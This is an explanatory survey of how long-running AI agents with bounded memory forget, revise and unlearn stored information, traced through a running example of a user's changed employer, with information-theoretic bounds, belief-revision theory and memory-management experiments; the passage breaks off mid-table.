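# Forgetting and unlearning in long-running AI agents with bounded memory

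## What an agent remembers and what it means to forget

An AI agent is a language model that works through tasks over many steps, calls tools such as a calendar or a booking site, and keeps some state between tasks. Its memory is any information from earlier work that can still affect what it does. Forgetting loosely means reducing that effect by removing information, barring it from use, or making it less likely to come up. Machine unlearning, a related field that predates language-model agents, aims to change a trained model so that chosen training data no longer influence it.

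Forgetting and unlearning have become practical concerns because some agents now run for months. Such an agent gathers more text than its model can read at once, and its notes go out of date as the world changes. Some of those notes are about people who may want them deleted.

Suppose a user, Dana, tells her agent in March that she works at Harrow Pike, a firm in Leeds, and has to be at her desk by nine. The agent stores the conversation and later writes a one-line summary, "Dana works at Harrow Pike in Leeds", and a rule for itself, "On weekdays, book trains that reach Leeds by 8:30". In September, Dana moves to a firm in York and tells the agent. In December, she asks it to erase the fact that she ever worked at Harrow Pike.

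### Where the information sits

Each call to a language model starts with a fresh context, as *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) puts it, so the software around the model has to supply whatever it needs from earlier calls. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) divides the sources this software can draw on into the context window, external memory and the model's parameters.

The context window is the text the model can read in a single call, including its instructions, the recent conversation and the output of tools. It holds what Dana said ten minutes ago word for word. The window has a fixed length, and models tend to neglect the middle of it. When a conversation outgrows the window, the software drops old turns or replaces them with a summary, and the lost detail can't be recovered from the summary. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives the example of a day-one instruction never to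 call the production database directly, which survives the first round of summarising but is gone by the third.

External memory consists of records stored outside the model. Software retrieves a few of them into the context when they seem relevant. Some records are raw, such as conversation turns and tool logs. Others are derived, meaning that the agent makes them from earlier records. Derived records include summaries, rules, user profiles, and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that let software search for texts with similar meanings. In another of Du's examples, a user corrects a date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February, and the agent condenses the three corrections into one record of her preference for putting the day before the month. The new record is shorter but leaves out the corrections it was based on. Dana's summary and rule are derived in the same way, and the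 rule doesn't mention her employer.

Parameters are the trained numerical weights of the model. Most agents don't change them while working, so Dana's job gets into them only if somebody later trains a model, or a small add-on set of weights, on her conversations. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an experience spread across weights has no clear location, which makes it much harder to expire or delete than a single entry in an external store. The paper also counts a fourth place, the model's internal activations, such as the cache of intermediate results that lets the computer avoid processing the same text twice. It distinguishes the places by where information persists, regardless of where it appears. A database record is still external memory while a copy of it is in the prompt, and clearing the prompt doesn't change the database.

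### One turn of the memory cycle

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, write the cycle in two lines:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(u_t, W_t, R(M_t, u_t))$$

$$M_{t+1} = \text{WRITE}(M_t, W_t, u_t, a_t)$$

Here $u_t$ is the user's message at turn $t$, $W_t$ is the recent conversation, $M_t$ is the external memory, and $R$ is the search that retrieves records from it. The model $\pi_\theta$, whose weights $\theta$ stay fixed, uses the message, the recent conversation and the retrieved records to produce a response or action $a_t$. The WRITE step then produces the memory for the next turn.

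Suppose Dana types "get me to work on Tuesday" in April. Nothing in the recent conversation mentions Leeds. The search returns the rule about trains, the model books the 7:42, and the WRITE step adds a log entry: "Booked 7:42 to Leeds for Dana's commute." The agent's own action has added another record from which anyone could infer where Dana works, and by September there could be a hundred like it.

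Du's version of the cycle also includes results from the environment, and he stresses that the update step should summarise, merge duplicates, resolve contradictions and sometimes delete, as well as append. He warns that what the agent remembers affects what it does, which determines what it writes next, so one bad entry can pollute the store for many steps. Researchers have studied the early part of the cycle far more than the late part. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) divided the cycle into ten stages and coded 435 works by the stages each one touched. Retrieval appeared in 269 works, writing in 200, forgetting in 66, and rollback, which undoes decisions caused by a bad record, in 27.

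### Why a stored record works as a belief

In the week after Dana's move, the agent still holds the old rule and books her a train to Leeds. The obvious explanation is that it believed she worked there, which can reasonably be read without any claim about consciousness. According to the entry on belief in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (2025), beliefs are commonly thought to be unified by their role in producing action, in that someone who believes something is typically disposed to act as if it were true. The entry distinguishes occurrent beliefs, which are currently in mind, from standing beliefs, which are stored.

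Andy Clark and David Chalmers applied this view to written records in *The Extended Mind* (1998). Their character Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook. To visit an exhibition, he looks up the museum's address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga remembers the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, because the entry plays the same role for him as memory does for Inga. Twin Otto is internally identical to Otto but once wrote down 51st Street by mistake, so he walks to 51st Street. An agent with a stale record, one that was true when written but has since been superseded, is in much the same position as Twin Otto.

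Not every line in a database qualifies as a belief. Otto rarely acts without consulting his notebook, can reach it easily, and automatically endorses its contents. (Clark and Chalmers add that he consciously endorsed each entry earlier, but they consider that condition arguable.) An agent's records meet these conditions unevenly. The search may rank a record so low that it never reaches the model, or the model may read a record and still rely on better evidence. The train rule, which is used every weekday, is close to Otto's notebook, while a log line from March that no query matches is hardly a belief.

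The philosopher Brie Gertler resists the argument. She grants that the notebook is as much a part of Otto's mind as his standing beliefs are, but concludes that standing beliefs matter less than people suppose, since only occurrent states are mental without qualification. This disagreement makes little difference to predicting what an agent will do, because on both views Dana's old rule affects behavior when it enters the context and the model acts on it.

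Control theory has a similar idea called a "belief state", a summary of past observations that a system uses in place of the true state of the world, which it cannot see. Du treats an agent's memory as its belief state. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) raises the difficulty that an agent's beliefs may be spread over stored records, retrieved text, summaries and parameters, so the agent can correct its summary about Dana and leave the rule as it was.

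The last link, from text in the context to action, has some experimental support. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for a position, or set them a task in which their choice of action implied one. They then had the models debate or read at length, and tested them again. After debates on moral and safety questions, GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% and its actions by 40.6%. Claude 4 Sonnet's stated beliefs shifted by 24.9% and its actions by 40.0%. Those models are old, and the added text was argument, not facts about a user. Still, the mismatch suggests that asking an agent questions may not be enough to test whether it has forgotten something, since it might answer "York" when asked where Dana works and still book trains to Leeds.

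### The operations called forgetting

In September, Dana wants the agent to behave correctly from then on, whereas in December she wants information removed. Xie and colleagues built a test of whether agents forget on request, and they treat replacing a fact and removing it as separate types of request. Their other types cover combinations of facts, whole categories such as medical history, periods of time, and unstated conclusions that stored facts imply. They criticize earlier tests for checking whether the agent gives the newest fact, which doesn't show whether the old one is still stored. "York" is the right answer after Dana's September request, but it doesn't show whether the agent has carried out her December one.

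Five operations go by the name of forgetting.

| Operation | Saves space? | Changes answers? | Erases information? | Dana's case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap with eviction | Yes | If the search would have found the evicted record | That copy at most | Meets neither request reliably |
| Decay | Only if removal follows | Gradually | No | Meets neither request reliably |
| Revocation | No, the archive grows | Yes | No | Meets the September request |
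| Deletion | Yes | If no other record carries the fact | That record only | Needed in December, for every record involved |
| Machine unlearning | No, the number of weights stays the same | Yes, if it works | Aims to remove the data's influence on the weights | Needed in December if training used her conversations |

A cap is a fixed limit on how much a memory may hold, and eviction removes records to stay within it, often the oldest or the least recently used. A record's age and last use have little to do with whether it is true. A store that evicts the oldest records first will lose Dana's conversation from March but keep the rule derived from it. Eviction also doesn't guarantee erasure. *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026) notes that a system may condense an item or move it to another store before dropping it from the active one.

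Decay lowers a record's retrieval score with time or disuse. Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *FSFM*, borrow the formula from Hermann Ebbinghaus's curve of human forgetting:

$$\text{Retention}(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

Retention is the probability that the system successfully retrieves the record, $t$ is the time since something last reinforced it, and $\lambda$ is the decay rate. At a rate of 0.01 per day, a record untouched for 180 days has about a 17% chance of retrieval. But if each use counts as reinforcement, the train rule hardly decays, because $t$ resets to zero every weekday. Its retention is still close to 1 on the day it becomes wrong. Decay does not satisfy the December request either. Ding and colleagues observe that a down-weighted record is still present and that the right query can retrieve it.

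Revocation bars a record from ordinary retrieval but keeps it in an archive. This works well for Dana's change in September, because the York record takes over and the agent can still help her with a tax return that covers her months in Leeds. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps every version of a record and moves a tag to whichever version is current. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) gives the principle behind such designs, that a withdrawn record should have no authority over present action and should be used only for audit or historical questions. But the agent has to know what kind of change it is dealing with. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish between a new state that replaces an old one, the correction of an error, and facts that hold side by side in different contexts. If Dana had taken the York job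 as a second, part-time post, replacing the old record with the newest one would have been a mistake.

Deletion removes only the targeted records from storage, so the conversation, the summary, the rule and each booking log must be deleted separately. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) found that deleting only the stored record left the fact in an agent's answers, summaries, plans and cache.

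Machine unlearning applies to parameters, where "no longer influence" has several formal definitions. The terms are easy to confuse, because Xie and colleagues call their task "memory unlearning" although it concerns external memory and leaves the weights untouched. Their standard requires that after the request, nobody can retrieve the information or infer it from what remains, the rest of the memory is intact, and the agent can still learn similar facts, such as Dana's next employer.

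### Three senses in which forgetting is "required"

People who argue that agents must forget tend to group different reasons together. Gu and colleagues, for example, list storage and computing costs, clutter, outdated facts, security and privacy as reasons for one mechanism. Such lists combine three separate claims, and evidence that could settle one does little to settle the others.

The claim of physical necessity is that a store of fixed size cannot keep an endless stream of new information in full detail. Mathematics can be used to prove how much information must be lost. The implications for a given agent depend on which limit is fixed. The context window always has a fixed limit, but an operator can often buy more disk space, and the summary of Dana's job takes up only a few dozen bytes. A full store may also compress its records instead of removing any.

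Testing the claim that agents perform better when they forget requires running the same agent on the same tasks with and without forgetting. The choice of forgetting operation matters, because a gain from hiding stale records does not justify destroying them. Gu and colleagues hold that a well-designed forgetting mechanism is as crucial as retention when resources are tight. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* is more cautious and favours reversible suppression or archiving when a record's future use is uncertain and the operator may lawfully keep it.

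Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (EU, 2016) requires a controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, to erase a person's data without undue delay in certain cases. These include when the data are no longer necessary for their original purpose, and when the person has withdrawn consent and no other legal ground for processing remains. The duty does not apply where processing is necessary for purposes such as meeting a legal obligation or defending a legal claim, so the company behind Dana's assistant might keep some booking logs if she were suing it over a missed train.

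Regulators have begun to apply these rules to agents. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, treats agents' memory as one source of data protection problems. According to Inside Privacy's legal commentary on the guidance, *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*, rights of access, rectification and erasure can extend to an agent's memories and logs. Dana wanted something like rectification in September and erasure in December.

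If Article 17 applies to Dana's request, the operator must carry out the erasure, even if it has unlimited disk space and no physical need to forget anything, and even if the agent serves her a little worse afterwards. Benchmark scores have no bearing on whether that duty exists, although checking whether an operator has met it is partly a technical problem.

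## Theory of memory: what a finite store must lose and why a growing one degrades

An agent must forget when its store has too few states to represent every combination of facts it might have to remember. A store of $B$ bits has at most $2^B$ states, while $N$ independent facts of $b$ bits each have $2^{Nb}$ possible combinations. Once $Nb$ exceeds $B$, at least two histories must leave the store in the same state, and the agent cannot tell them apart afterwards.

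### A store of fixed size

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, turn this into a bound on each fact, which they call the "Shannon wall" after the founder of information theory. In their set-up the agent fills its store first, and only then does someone pick one of the $N$ facts at random and ask for it. On average the store can supply at most $B/N$ bits about that fact. The uncertainty that remains, $H$, satisfies

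$$H \ge b\left(1-\frac{1}{x}\right), \qquad x=\frac{Nb}{B},$$

whenever the load $x$ is above 1.

Suppose a warehouse agent has 8,000 bits of memory and must remember which of 256 bays each of 2,000 parcels went to. A bay number takes 8 bits, so the facts come to 16,000 bits and the load is 2. The store can supply 4 bits per parcel on average, half of what it takes to name a bay. How to spend those bits is up to the designer. The agent could keep 1,000 bay numbers whole and guess the rest, and it would then name the wrong bay about 50% of the time. Or it could keep the first half of every bay number, which narrows each parcel down to 16 bays, and be wrong about 94% of the time. Both schemes lose the same amount of information. (The floor on the error rate that Chen and colleagues derive is 37.5% in this case.)

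In the proof, $B$ includes everything the agent can read when it answers, including an external database. Moving records from the context window into files therefore raises $B$, but the bound still applies. Better search doesn't remove the bound either, because retrieving the most relevant records can't yield more information than the store holds.

The bound assumes the facts are independent. If a parcel's bay follows from its postcode, one short rule replaces 2,000 entries. Dana's hundred booking logs are closer to this case, because "7:42 to Leeds every weekday from April, except these nine dates" preserves nearly everything in them. Chen and colleagues also trained small models that compress their whole input into a fixed state. Recall failed on half the queries at loads between 0.82 and 1.03, close to the predicted 1. But the team had fitted the number of usable bits per state variable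 to the data, which makes the agreement weaker evidence. Their test with compressible values gave mixed results.

Wu (2026), in *Representational Acquisition Under Bounded Resources*, proves a related bound for yes-or-no facts that allows for some errors:

$$s \ge \sum_i \left[1 - h(v_i)\right], \qquad h(v) = -v\log_2 v-(1-v)\log_2(1-v).$$

Here $s$ is the store's size in bits and $v_i$ is the error rate on fact $i$. A fact the agent always gets right takes one bit, and one it answers by coin toss takes none. A 1,000-bit store can therefore hold 1,000 facts perfectly. If the agent must then hold 500 new facts perfectly, only 500 bits remain for the original 1,000, so the average error rate on those must be at least 11%. A bad update rule could make it much higher. Wu stresses that the bound doesn't predict which memories a particular system will lose.

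The amount of memory an agent needs also depends on what people will ask it. Wu points out that one bit is enough for any number of successive yes-or-no facts if only the latest matters, because each overwrites the last. An agent that needs only Dana's current employer can run for decades in the same few bytes, but one that must list every employer she has ever had needs more memory with each job.

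Adding storage later makes room for new records but doesn't restore distinctions that compression has already erased. Suppose the agent's summary of the March conversation says only "Dana works in Leeds", and the software discards the conversation. The record is now the same whether Dana named Harrow Pike or another firm. Wu proves that no procedure can recover the right firm in both cases from that record plus any amount of blank storage, and that even a randomised guess will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. If the conversation survives in an archive, the two cases remain distinguishable, because the archive is part of what the agent retained. In December, Dana wants the two cases merged, so that what is left looks the same as if she had worked somewhere else.

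An agent that stores text is usually limited more by how much it can read for each answer than by disk space. At 200 bytes a record, a one-terabyte disk holds five billion records, and an agent that wrote one every second would take about 160 years to fill it. Screen recordings would fill it much sooner. Wu gives an extreme example of the reading limit, with 24 yes-or-no facts and questions of the form "are all of these true?" about any selection of them. An agent that can make 24 reads per question needs only 24 bits of storage, but an agent that can make only one read needs 16,777,215 bits, because every possible question needs its own stored answer. An agent that works from a handful of retrieved records can therefore be unable to use a fact it has stored.

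### A store that keeps growing

Most agents search their records by meaning, returning those whose embeddings are closest to the query's. Dana can ask "who was I with in the spring?" and get the note about Harrow Pike, although the question and the note share almost no words. The search also brings up a hundred train bookings to Leeds, which are close in meaning too and compete with the note. *The Price of Meaning* (Barman, Starenky and colleagues, 2026) calls this competition "interference" and argues that no memory searched by meaning can avoid it.

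Their result on forgetting needs two assumptions. The retrieval score must rise with the inner product of query and record, as it does in ordinary embedding search. And the space of meanings must have a finite local dimension, so that there is always some chance of a new record landing close to an old one. (The team's estimates of that dimension are around 10 to 15, even for embeddings with 1,024 coordinates.) Other theorems in the paper add assumptions: that only meaning determines relevance, that the encoder is optimal for a limited budget, and that some items never stored lie close to a weighted average of stored ones. The chance of still retrieving a given record is

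$$R = e^{-\mu\Lambda},$$

where $\Lambda$ is the expected number of records that have arrived since and $\mu$ is the share of them that land close enough to compete. The product $\mu\Lambda$ is the expected number of close competitors, and if they arrive at random, $e^{-\mu\Lambda}$ is the probability that there are none. When $\Lambda$ grows without limit, $R$ falls to zero.

With $\mu$ set at 0.0001 for illustration, the formula gives:

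| New records | Expected close competitors | Retention, $e^{-\mu\Lambda}$ | Chance of a place in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.90 | above 0.999 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.37 | above 0.999 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.00005 | 0.46 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

The last column is an inference that goes beyond the paper. It covers a system that passes ten results to the model, and it assumes that every close competitor outranks the record. Returning more results delays the decline a good deal but doesn't stop it.

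Barman and colleagues don't analyze a capped store, so applying their formula to one is also an inference. Suppose a store holds $M$ records that all compete with one another and the search returns a single result. Each record has a chance of $e^{-\mu M}$ of being found, so the agent can expect to find $Me^{-\mu M}$ of them. With the same $\mu$, that is about 905 records in a store of 1,000, about 3,680 in one of 10,000, and about 5 in one of 100,000. The expected number peaks at $M = 1/\mu$, or 10,000 records. Lowering a cap below that point reduces the expected total, while in a larger store the agent could find more if some records left the search. This calculation treats every record as equally worth finding, which is rarely true of an agent's memory.

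The team tested five kinds of memory. They stored 100 facts from Wikipedia among up to 10,000 competitors in a vector database and in a graph linking records with similar embeddings, then measured recall over 30 simulated days. They fitted the results to a curve of the form $t^{-b}$, in which a larger $b$ means faster forgetting. With 10,000 competitors, $b$ was 0.44 for the database and 0.48 for the graph. With no competitors, the database's $b$ was below 0.01. For facts placed in the context window of Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model from 2024, recall was almost perfect with fewer than 100 competitors but fell to nearly zero at 200. The same model also answered 14,267 factual questions from its weights alone. It was right every time when the fact had fewer than 50 similar neighbours in Wikipedia, and 11% of the time when there were more than 1,000, although facts in crowded areas may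 be harder for other reasons too.

The exception was keyword search with BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query, which showed no forgetting. Its results agreed with semantic search on only 15.5% of queries, and Barman and colleagues conclude that it "escaped interference by escaping usefulness". That conclusion is too strong, because the 15.5% measures how often the two methods agree, not how often either is right. For a query that contains the words "Harrow Pike", keyword search is probably the better choice, though it would miss a record that says only "Dana's old firm".

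The size of the measured effect also depends partly on the set-up. The team made retrieval scores decay with age, added noise that grew with age, and calibrated the decay rate to reproduce the $b$ of 0.46 from their own earlier study. The control without competitors suggests that decay alone isn't responsible, but the noise may matter a lot. They report that padding the embeddings with zeros, from 1,024 to 4,096 coordinates, makes no difference, yet they list a $b$ of 0.831 before padding and 0.308 after it. Padding with zeros can't change how similar two records are, so the drop probably comes from the artificial noise, which they spread over all the coordinates. They also declare a financial interest in a company, Dynamis Labs. These problems don't affect the theorem, which establishes that interference exists but not how large it is.

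Meaning-based search can also wrongly identify something as stored. Psychologists test people's false memories with lists of related words that leave out the obvious one, such as "sleep". In a test with 24 such lists, the vector database accepted 58% of the missing words, even with a threshold strict enough to reject unrelated words. If the missing word's embedding is a weighted average of the listed words' embeddings, its score is the same weighted average of their scores, so any threshold that accepts all of them also accepts the missing word. A language model with the list in its context rejected every missing word because it could check the list.

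The dimension of the embedding also limits embedding search, regardless of noise or age. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) shows that it restricts how many different sets of top results a search can return. *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (2026) summarises a related proof that once a store has more records than the dimension plus one, no linear boundary can separate every possible set of relevant records from the rest. In two dimensions, for example, if four records sit at the corners of a square, no straight line can separate one diagonal pair from the other. Weller and colleagues built a test from very simple queries, and the leading embedding models of 2025 failed it. But these limits apply to arbitrary sets of records, and many agents may never need the sets their search can't return.

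### Giving up a belief and what rests on it

An agent that gives up a record also has to deal with what it concluded from that record. The dominant theory of how to do this is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains that AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a set $K$ of sentences that contains everything that follows from it. Revision adds a belief and removes whatever conflicts with it, which is what Dana asks for in September. Her December request is closer to contraction, which *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) describes as removing a belief without asserting its negation. The agent should end up with no view on whether Dana ever worked at Harrow Pike, rather than believing that she never did.

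Contraction takes more than striking out a sentence. Suppose the agent believes that Dana works at Harrow Pike and that everyone at Harrow Pike works in Leeds, and it has to give up the belief that she works in Leeds. Removing that sentence alone achieves nothing, because the other two imply it. At least one of them has to go as well, and logic doesn't settle which. AGM takes all the largest subsets of $K$ that no longer imply the unwanted sentence $p$, written $K \bot p$, uses a selection function $\gamma$ to choose the best of them, and keeps what the chosen subsets have in common:

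$$K \div p = \bigcap \gamma(K \bot p).$$

The preferences behind $\gamma$ must come from elsewhere. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by "entrenchment", roughly how useful they are in inquiry and deliberation, and giving up the least entrenched.

AGM also aims to lose as little as possible, and its Recovery rule is a poor fit for erasure. The rule requires that if the agent removes $p$ and later adds it back, every original belief returns. The encyclopedia's counterexample is a reader who learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then finds out that the book is a novel and stops believing she had children at all. If a reliable source later says that Cleopatra had a child, the reader shouldn't automatically go back to believing that she had a son and a daughter. Suppose Dana asks her agent to forget that she ever worked in Leeds. To satisfy Recovery, the agent would have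 to retain something equivalent to "if Dana worked in Leeds, it was at Harrow Pike". Anyone who knew that she had worked in Leeds could then use this to find the name of the firm.

Many logicians prefer a belief base, which lists only the beliefs an agent holds independently, so that derived beliefs are dropped when they lose their support. The encyclopedia illustrates the difference with Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately. Bob infers the second from the first, because he believes that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When they learn that the party won't, Abe still expects her to vote for it and Bob expects her to vote against. An agent's derived records tend to look like Abe's beliefs even when the agent reached them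 the way Bob did. The rule about reaching Leeds by 8:30, for example, is a line of text with nothing to show that it depends on Dana's job.

*From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) lists several criticisms of AGM: it has no internal way to mark which beliefs are derived, its belief sets are infinite, and exact revision is computationally intractable in the worst case. Truth maintenance, an older approach, is less elegant but closer to something an engineer could build. In Jon Doyle's 1979 system, each belief is a node marked IN or OUT according to whether the system currently accepts it. Each node carries justifications, which record the other nodes it depends on. When a node goes OUT, the system follows these links and marks as OUT every belief that has no other support.

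With such links, Dana's train rule would depend on her job at Harrow Pike and her nine o'clock start, and it would go OUT when she changed jobs. If she also took a weekday class in Leeds at 8:45, that second justification would keep the rule IN. Justifications must not be circular, but an agent's memory cycle easily makes them so. The rule leads to bookings, the bookings go into the log, and an agent that later summarises the log will conclude that Dana commutes to Leeds, which seems to confirm the rule.

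Several recent projects bring this idea to language-model agents, and the hard part is getting the links. *PACMI* (2026) describes a truth maintenance system for memories in ordinary language, but human-readable text doesn't come with justifications, and the benchmark's annotations supplied them. The obvious substitute is to log which records the model read when it wrote a new one. *MemShift* (2026) cautions that such a log only approximates what the new record really depends on. (A model may read ten records and use one.)

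Discarding everything derived from a corrected fact removes too much. In the test data of *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026), only about a quarter of the conclusions that depended on the corrected fact were wrong afterwards. *TRACE* (2026) therefore works in two steps. A scanner proposes pairs of records in which the later one might invalidate the earlier, and a verifier checks each pair against the original observations. For example, a confirmed change of destination can invalidate an itinerary, but a later chat about train travel does not. Both steps rely on a model's judgement, so they may miss some dependencies.

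*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) reports that an agent that recorded the basis for each of its verdicts was nearly as safe as one that rechecked everything, and made 37% fewer verification calls. None of the ordinary memory systems that *MEME* (2026) tested in their default configurations could reliably carry a change through to the facts that depended on it. Most had stored both the change and the rule connecting it to other facts, but failed to retrieve or use the change. The best result, from Claude Opus 4.7 working with files, closed part of the gap at about 23 times the baseline token cost.

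### Whether agents must therefore delete

None of these results shows that a long-running agent has to delete records. A size limit forces some loss once independent facts exceed the store's capacity, but it doesn't determine which ones are lost. An agent could meet its limit by dropping Dana's restaurant preferences and keeping everything about Harrow Pike.

Interference gives a better reason to remove records from search, though not necessarily from storage. In the formula, retention depends on how many records compete for a query. Suppose Dana's note about Harrow Pike has ten close competitors in a store of 100,000 records, and nine of them are old bookings. If the software labels those nine as inactive and searches only active records, one competitor is left and retention rises from 0.00005 to 0.37. Deleting the nine would have the same effect on retention. Restricting the search to records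 about work would help less, because close competitors tend to share the note's subject.

Exact keys avoid the competition. If the agent keeps a field for Dana's current employer, it can look up that field without ranking anything, but this works only for questions that somebody foresaw. Verification, in which a model reads the retrieved records and rejects the wrong ones, helps only when the right record is among them. Barman and colleagues recognise an exact record of events and an external verifier as ways out of their theorem. They argue that filters and mixtures of keyword and semantic search only move a system along the trade-off, since the semantic part still suffers interference whenever the system uses it. That is a fair point about the theorem, but an agent can still find the right record by keyword. Deletion has the advantage that it doesn't depend on labels, which can be wrong.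 A stale record can do harm only if it reaches the model and the model relies on it.

Belief revision doesn't require deletion either. A truth maintenance system revokes a belief by marking its node OUT, but keeps the node and its justifications. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) also distinguishes deletion from invalidation, which can preserve the evidence for a past belief.

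Dependency links are still useful for Dana's December request, because they are the best way to find everything that came from the March conversation. But a link that names Harrow Pike is itself a record of where she worked, so the software has to delete it too, after tracing it. If the software deletes the conversation and its links first, nothing connects her request to the train rule, and the agent keeps a rule that sends her to Leeds.

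## Experiments that compare keeping everything with selective deletion

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents work better after deleting records from their memory. They used three agents that ran mainly on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. EHRAgent writes code to answer questions about electronic health records. AgentDriver plans a car's path over the next few seconds. The CIC-IoT agent reads network traffic statistics and picks the type of attack from a list of 34.

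All three agents learn only through memory. After a task, the agent may store the task and what it did. On a new task, the software retrieves the most similar past tasks (four for EHRAgent, one for AgentDriver, three for CIC-IoT) and shows them to the model as worked examples. A bad record in these experiments is already wrong when the agent writes it, whereas the record of Dana's employer was correct in March and had become wrong by September.

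### What the agent lets in

The team tried four rules for adding records. A fixed memory never grows. Adding everything stores every run, right or wrong. Coarse selection stores the runs that a language model approves, which for EHRAgent means the runs that the agent itself considers finished. Strict selection stands in for a human checker and compares each run with the correct answer. EHRAgent's results were:

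| Rule for adding | Accuracy | Records at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory | 16.9% | 100 |
| Add everything | 13.0% | 2,411 |
| Coarse selection | 31.4% | 1,881 |
| Strict selection | 38.9% | 1,012 |

Keeping everything was the worst choice, but the table doesn't show that large memories are bad. EHRAgent started with 100 records, so it must have added about 2,311, and at 13% accuracy about 2,000 of those were wrong. The coarse rule let in 1,781 runs, but only about 725 of the agent's answers were right in that experiment, so well over half of what it stored was wrong too. The agent still scored almost twice as well under the coarse rule as it did with only its original 100 examples.

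AgentDriver provides a cleaner comparison because its coarse and strict memories ended up nearly the same size, at 1,161 and 1,178 records. It succeeded on 37.0% of tasks with the coarse memory and 50.9% with the strict one. The difference was smaller for CIC-IoT, at 60.7% with the coarse memory (1,083 records) and 63.3% with the strict one (860 records).

The strict rule uses the answer key, an advantage few deployed agents have. Dana will complain if her agent books the wrong train, but a hospital that asks EHRAgent to count patients usually doesn't know the right number in advance. The strict results therefore show what selection can achieve with very good feedback.

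### How a bad record spreads

Xiong and colleagues explain these results by a tendency they call "experience-following". The more closely a new task resembled the retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. For EHRAgent, they measured task similarity with embeddings and code similarity with a plagiarism detector. A close match helps when the stored run is right but helps little when it is wrong, and agents with noisy memories did poorly even on tasks very similar to ones they had seen.

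The agent then stores the new run, including the mistake, and may retrieve it for a later task. The team calls this "error propagation". The same loop made Dana's train bookings seem to confirm the rule that led to them.

A simple model, which is not from the paper, shows how strong this can be. Suppose each new run copies one earlier run, and comes out right with probability $p$ if the earlier run was right and $q$ if it was wrong. If the agent stores everything, its accuracy settles at

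$$x = \frac{q}{1-p+q}.$$

With $p$ at 0.8 and $q$ at 0.05, that is 20%, whereas an agent that stores only its right answers stays at 80%. Growth can help because a bigger memory is more likely to contain a close match, but the model leaves this out.

To measure error propagation, the team ran AgentDriver in pairs. One agent retrieved its own past outputs, while the other retrieved the same examples with the correct path in place of the agent's. The agent using its own outputs performed worse from the start, and the gap kept widening under the add-everything and coarse rules. Under the strict rule, it caught up and overtook the other agent after roughly 2,000 tasks, perhaps because a model can follow its own acceptable answers more easily than perfect ones. In another test, the team added random errors to a fixed memory, and performance dropped quickly within 500 tasks even though the agent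 had stored nothing new.

### Three rules for deleting

The team then combined coarse and strict selection with three deletion rules. Periodic deletion removes records that the agent hardly uses. If $f_t$ is the number of times the agent has retrieved a record by time $t$, and $t'$ is the start of the period, the record goes when

$$f_t - f_{t'} \le \alpha.$$

EHRAgent used a period of 200 tasks and an $\alpha$ of 0, so it deleted any record that no task had retrieved during the period. The other two agents used a period of 300 tasks and an $\alpha$ of 1.

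History-based deletion looks at how well the agent did on the tasks for which it retrieved a record. Once the agent has used the record about five times, the record goes if

$$\frac{1}{f_t}\sum_{m=1}^{f_t}\Phi_m \le \beta,$$

where $\Phi_m$ is the evaluator's score for the $m$-th of those tasks and $\beta$ is a threshold. The evaluator is the same one that decides what to add, so the strict version again consults the answer key. The rule is crude about blame. EHRAgent sees four examples at a time, and a good record that keeps appearing beside bad ones will get a poor average.

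The third rule combines the other two, and here the paper's printed formula can't be right. It multiplies the two conditions, each of which is 1 for "delete" and 0 for "keep". The product is 1 only when both rules would delete the record, so the combined rule should remove fewer records than either rule alone. In all six comparisons it left the smallest memory. The program must delete a record when either rule says so, which corresponds to

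$$1-(1-\phi_{\text{period}})(1-\phi_{\text{history}}).$$

The printed limit on memory size under periodic deletion, $\alpha(t'-t)K$, is also wrong. Since $t'$ is the earlier time, it can never be positive, and with EHRAgent's $\alpha$ of 0 it equals zero, although the agent kept about 300 records. The right limit comes from sharing out the retrievals. If each task retrieves $K$ records, the period contains $K(t-t')$ retrievals, and every survivor needs at least $\alpha+1$ of them. The number of survivors $M$ therefore satisfies

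$$M \le \frac{K(t-t')}{\alpha+1}.$$

That allows 800 surviving records for EHRAgent, 450 for CIC-IoT and 150 for AgentDriver. But AgentDriver finished with 467 records under strict selection, more than 150 surviving records and 300 new ones combined. The program probably exempts recent records from deletion or uses a looser threshold than the paper describes.

The scores, with the final number of records in brackets, were:

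| Evaluator | Deletion rule | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
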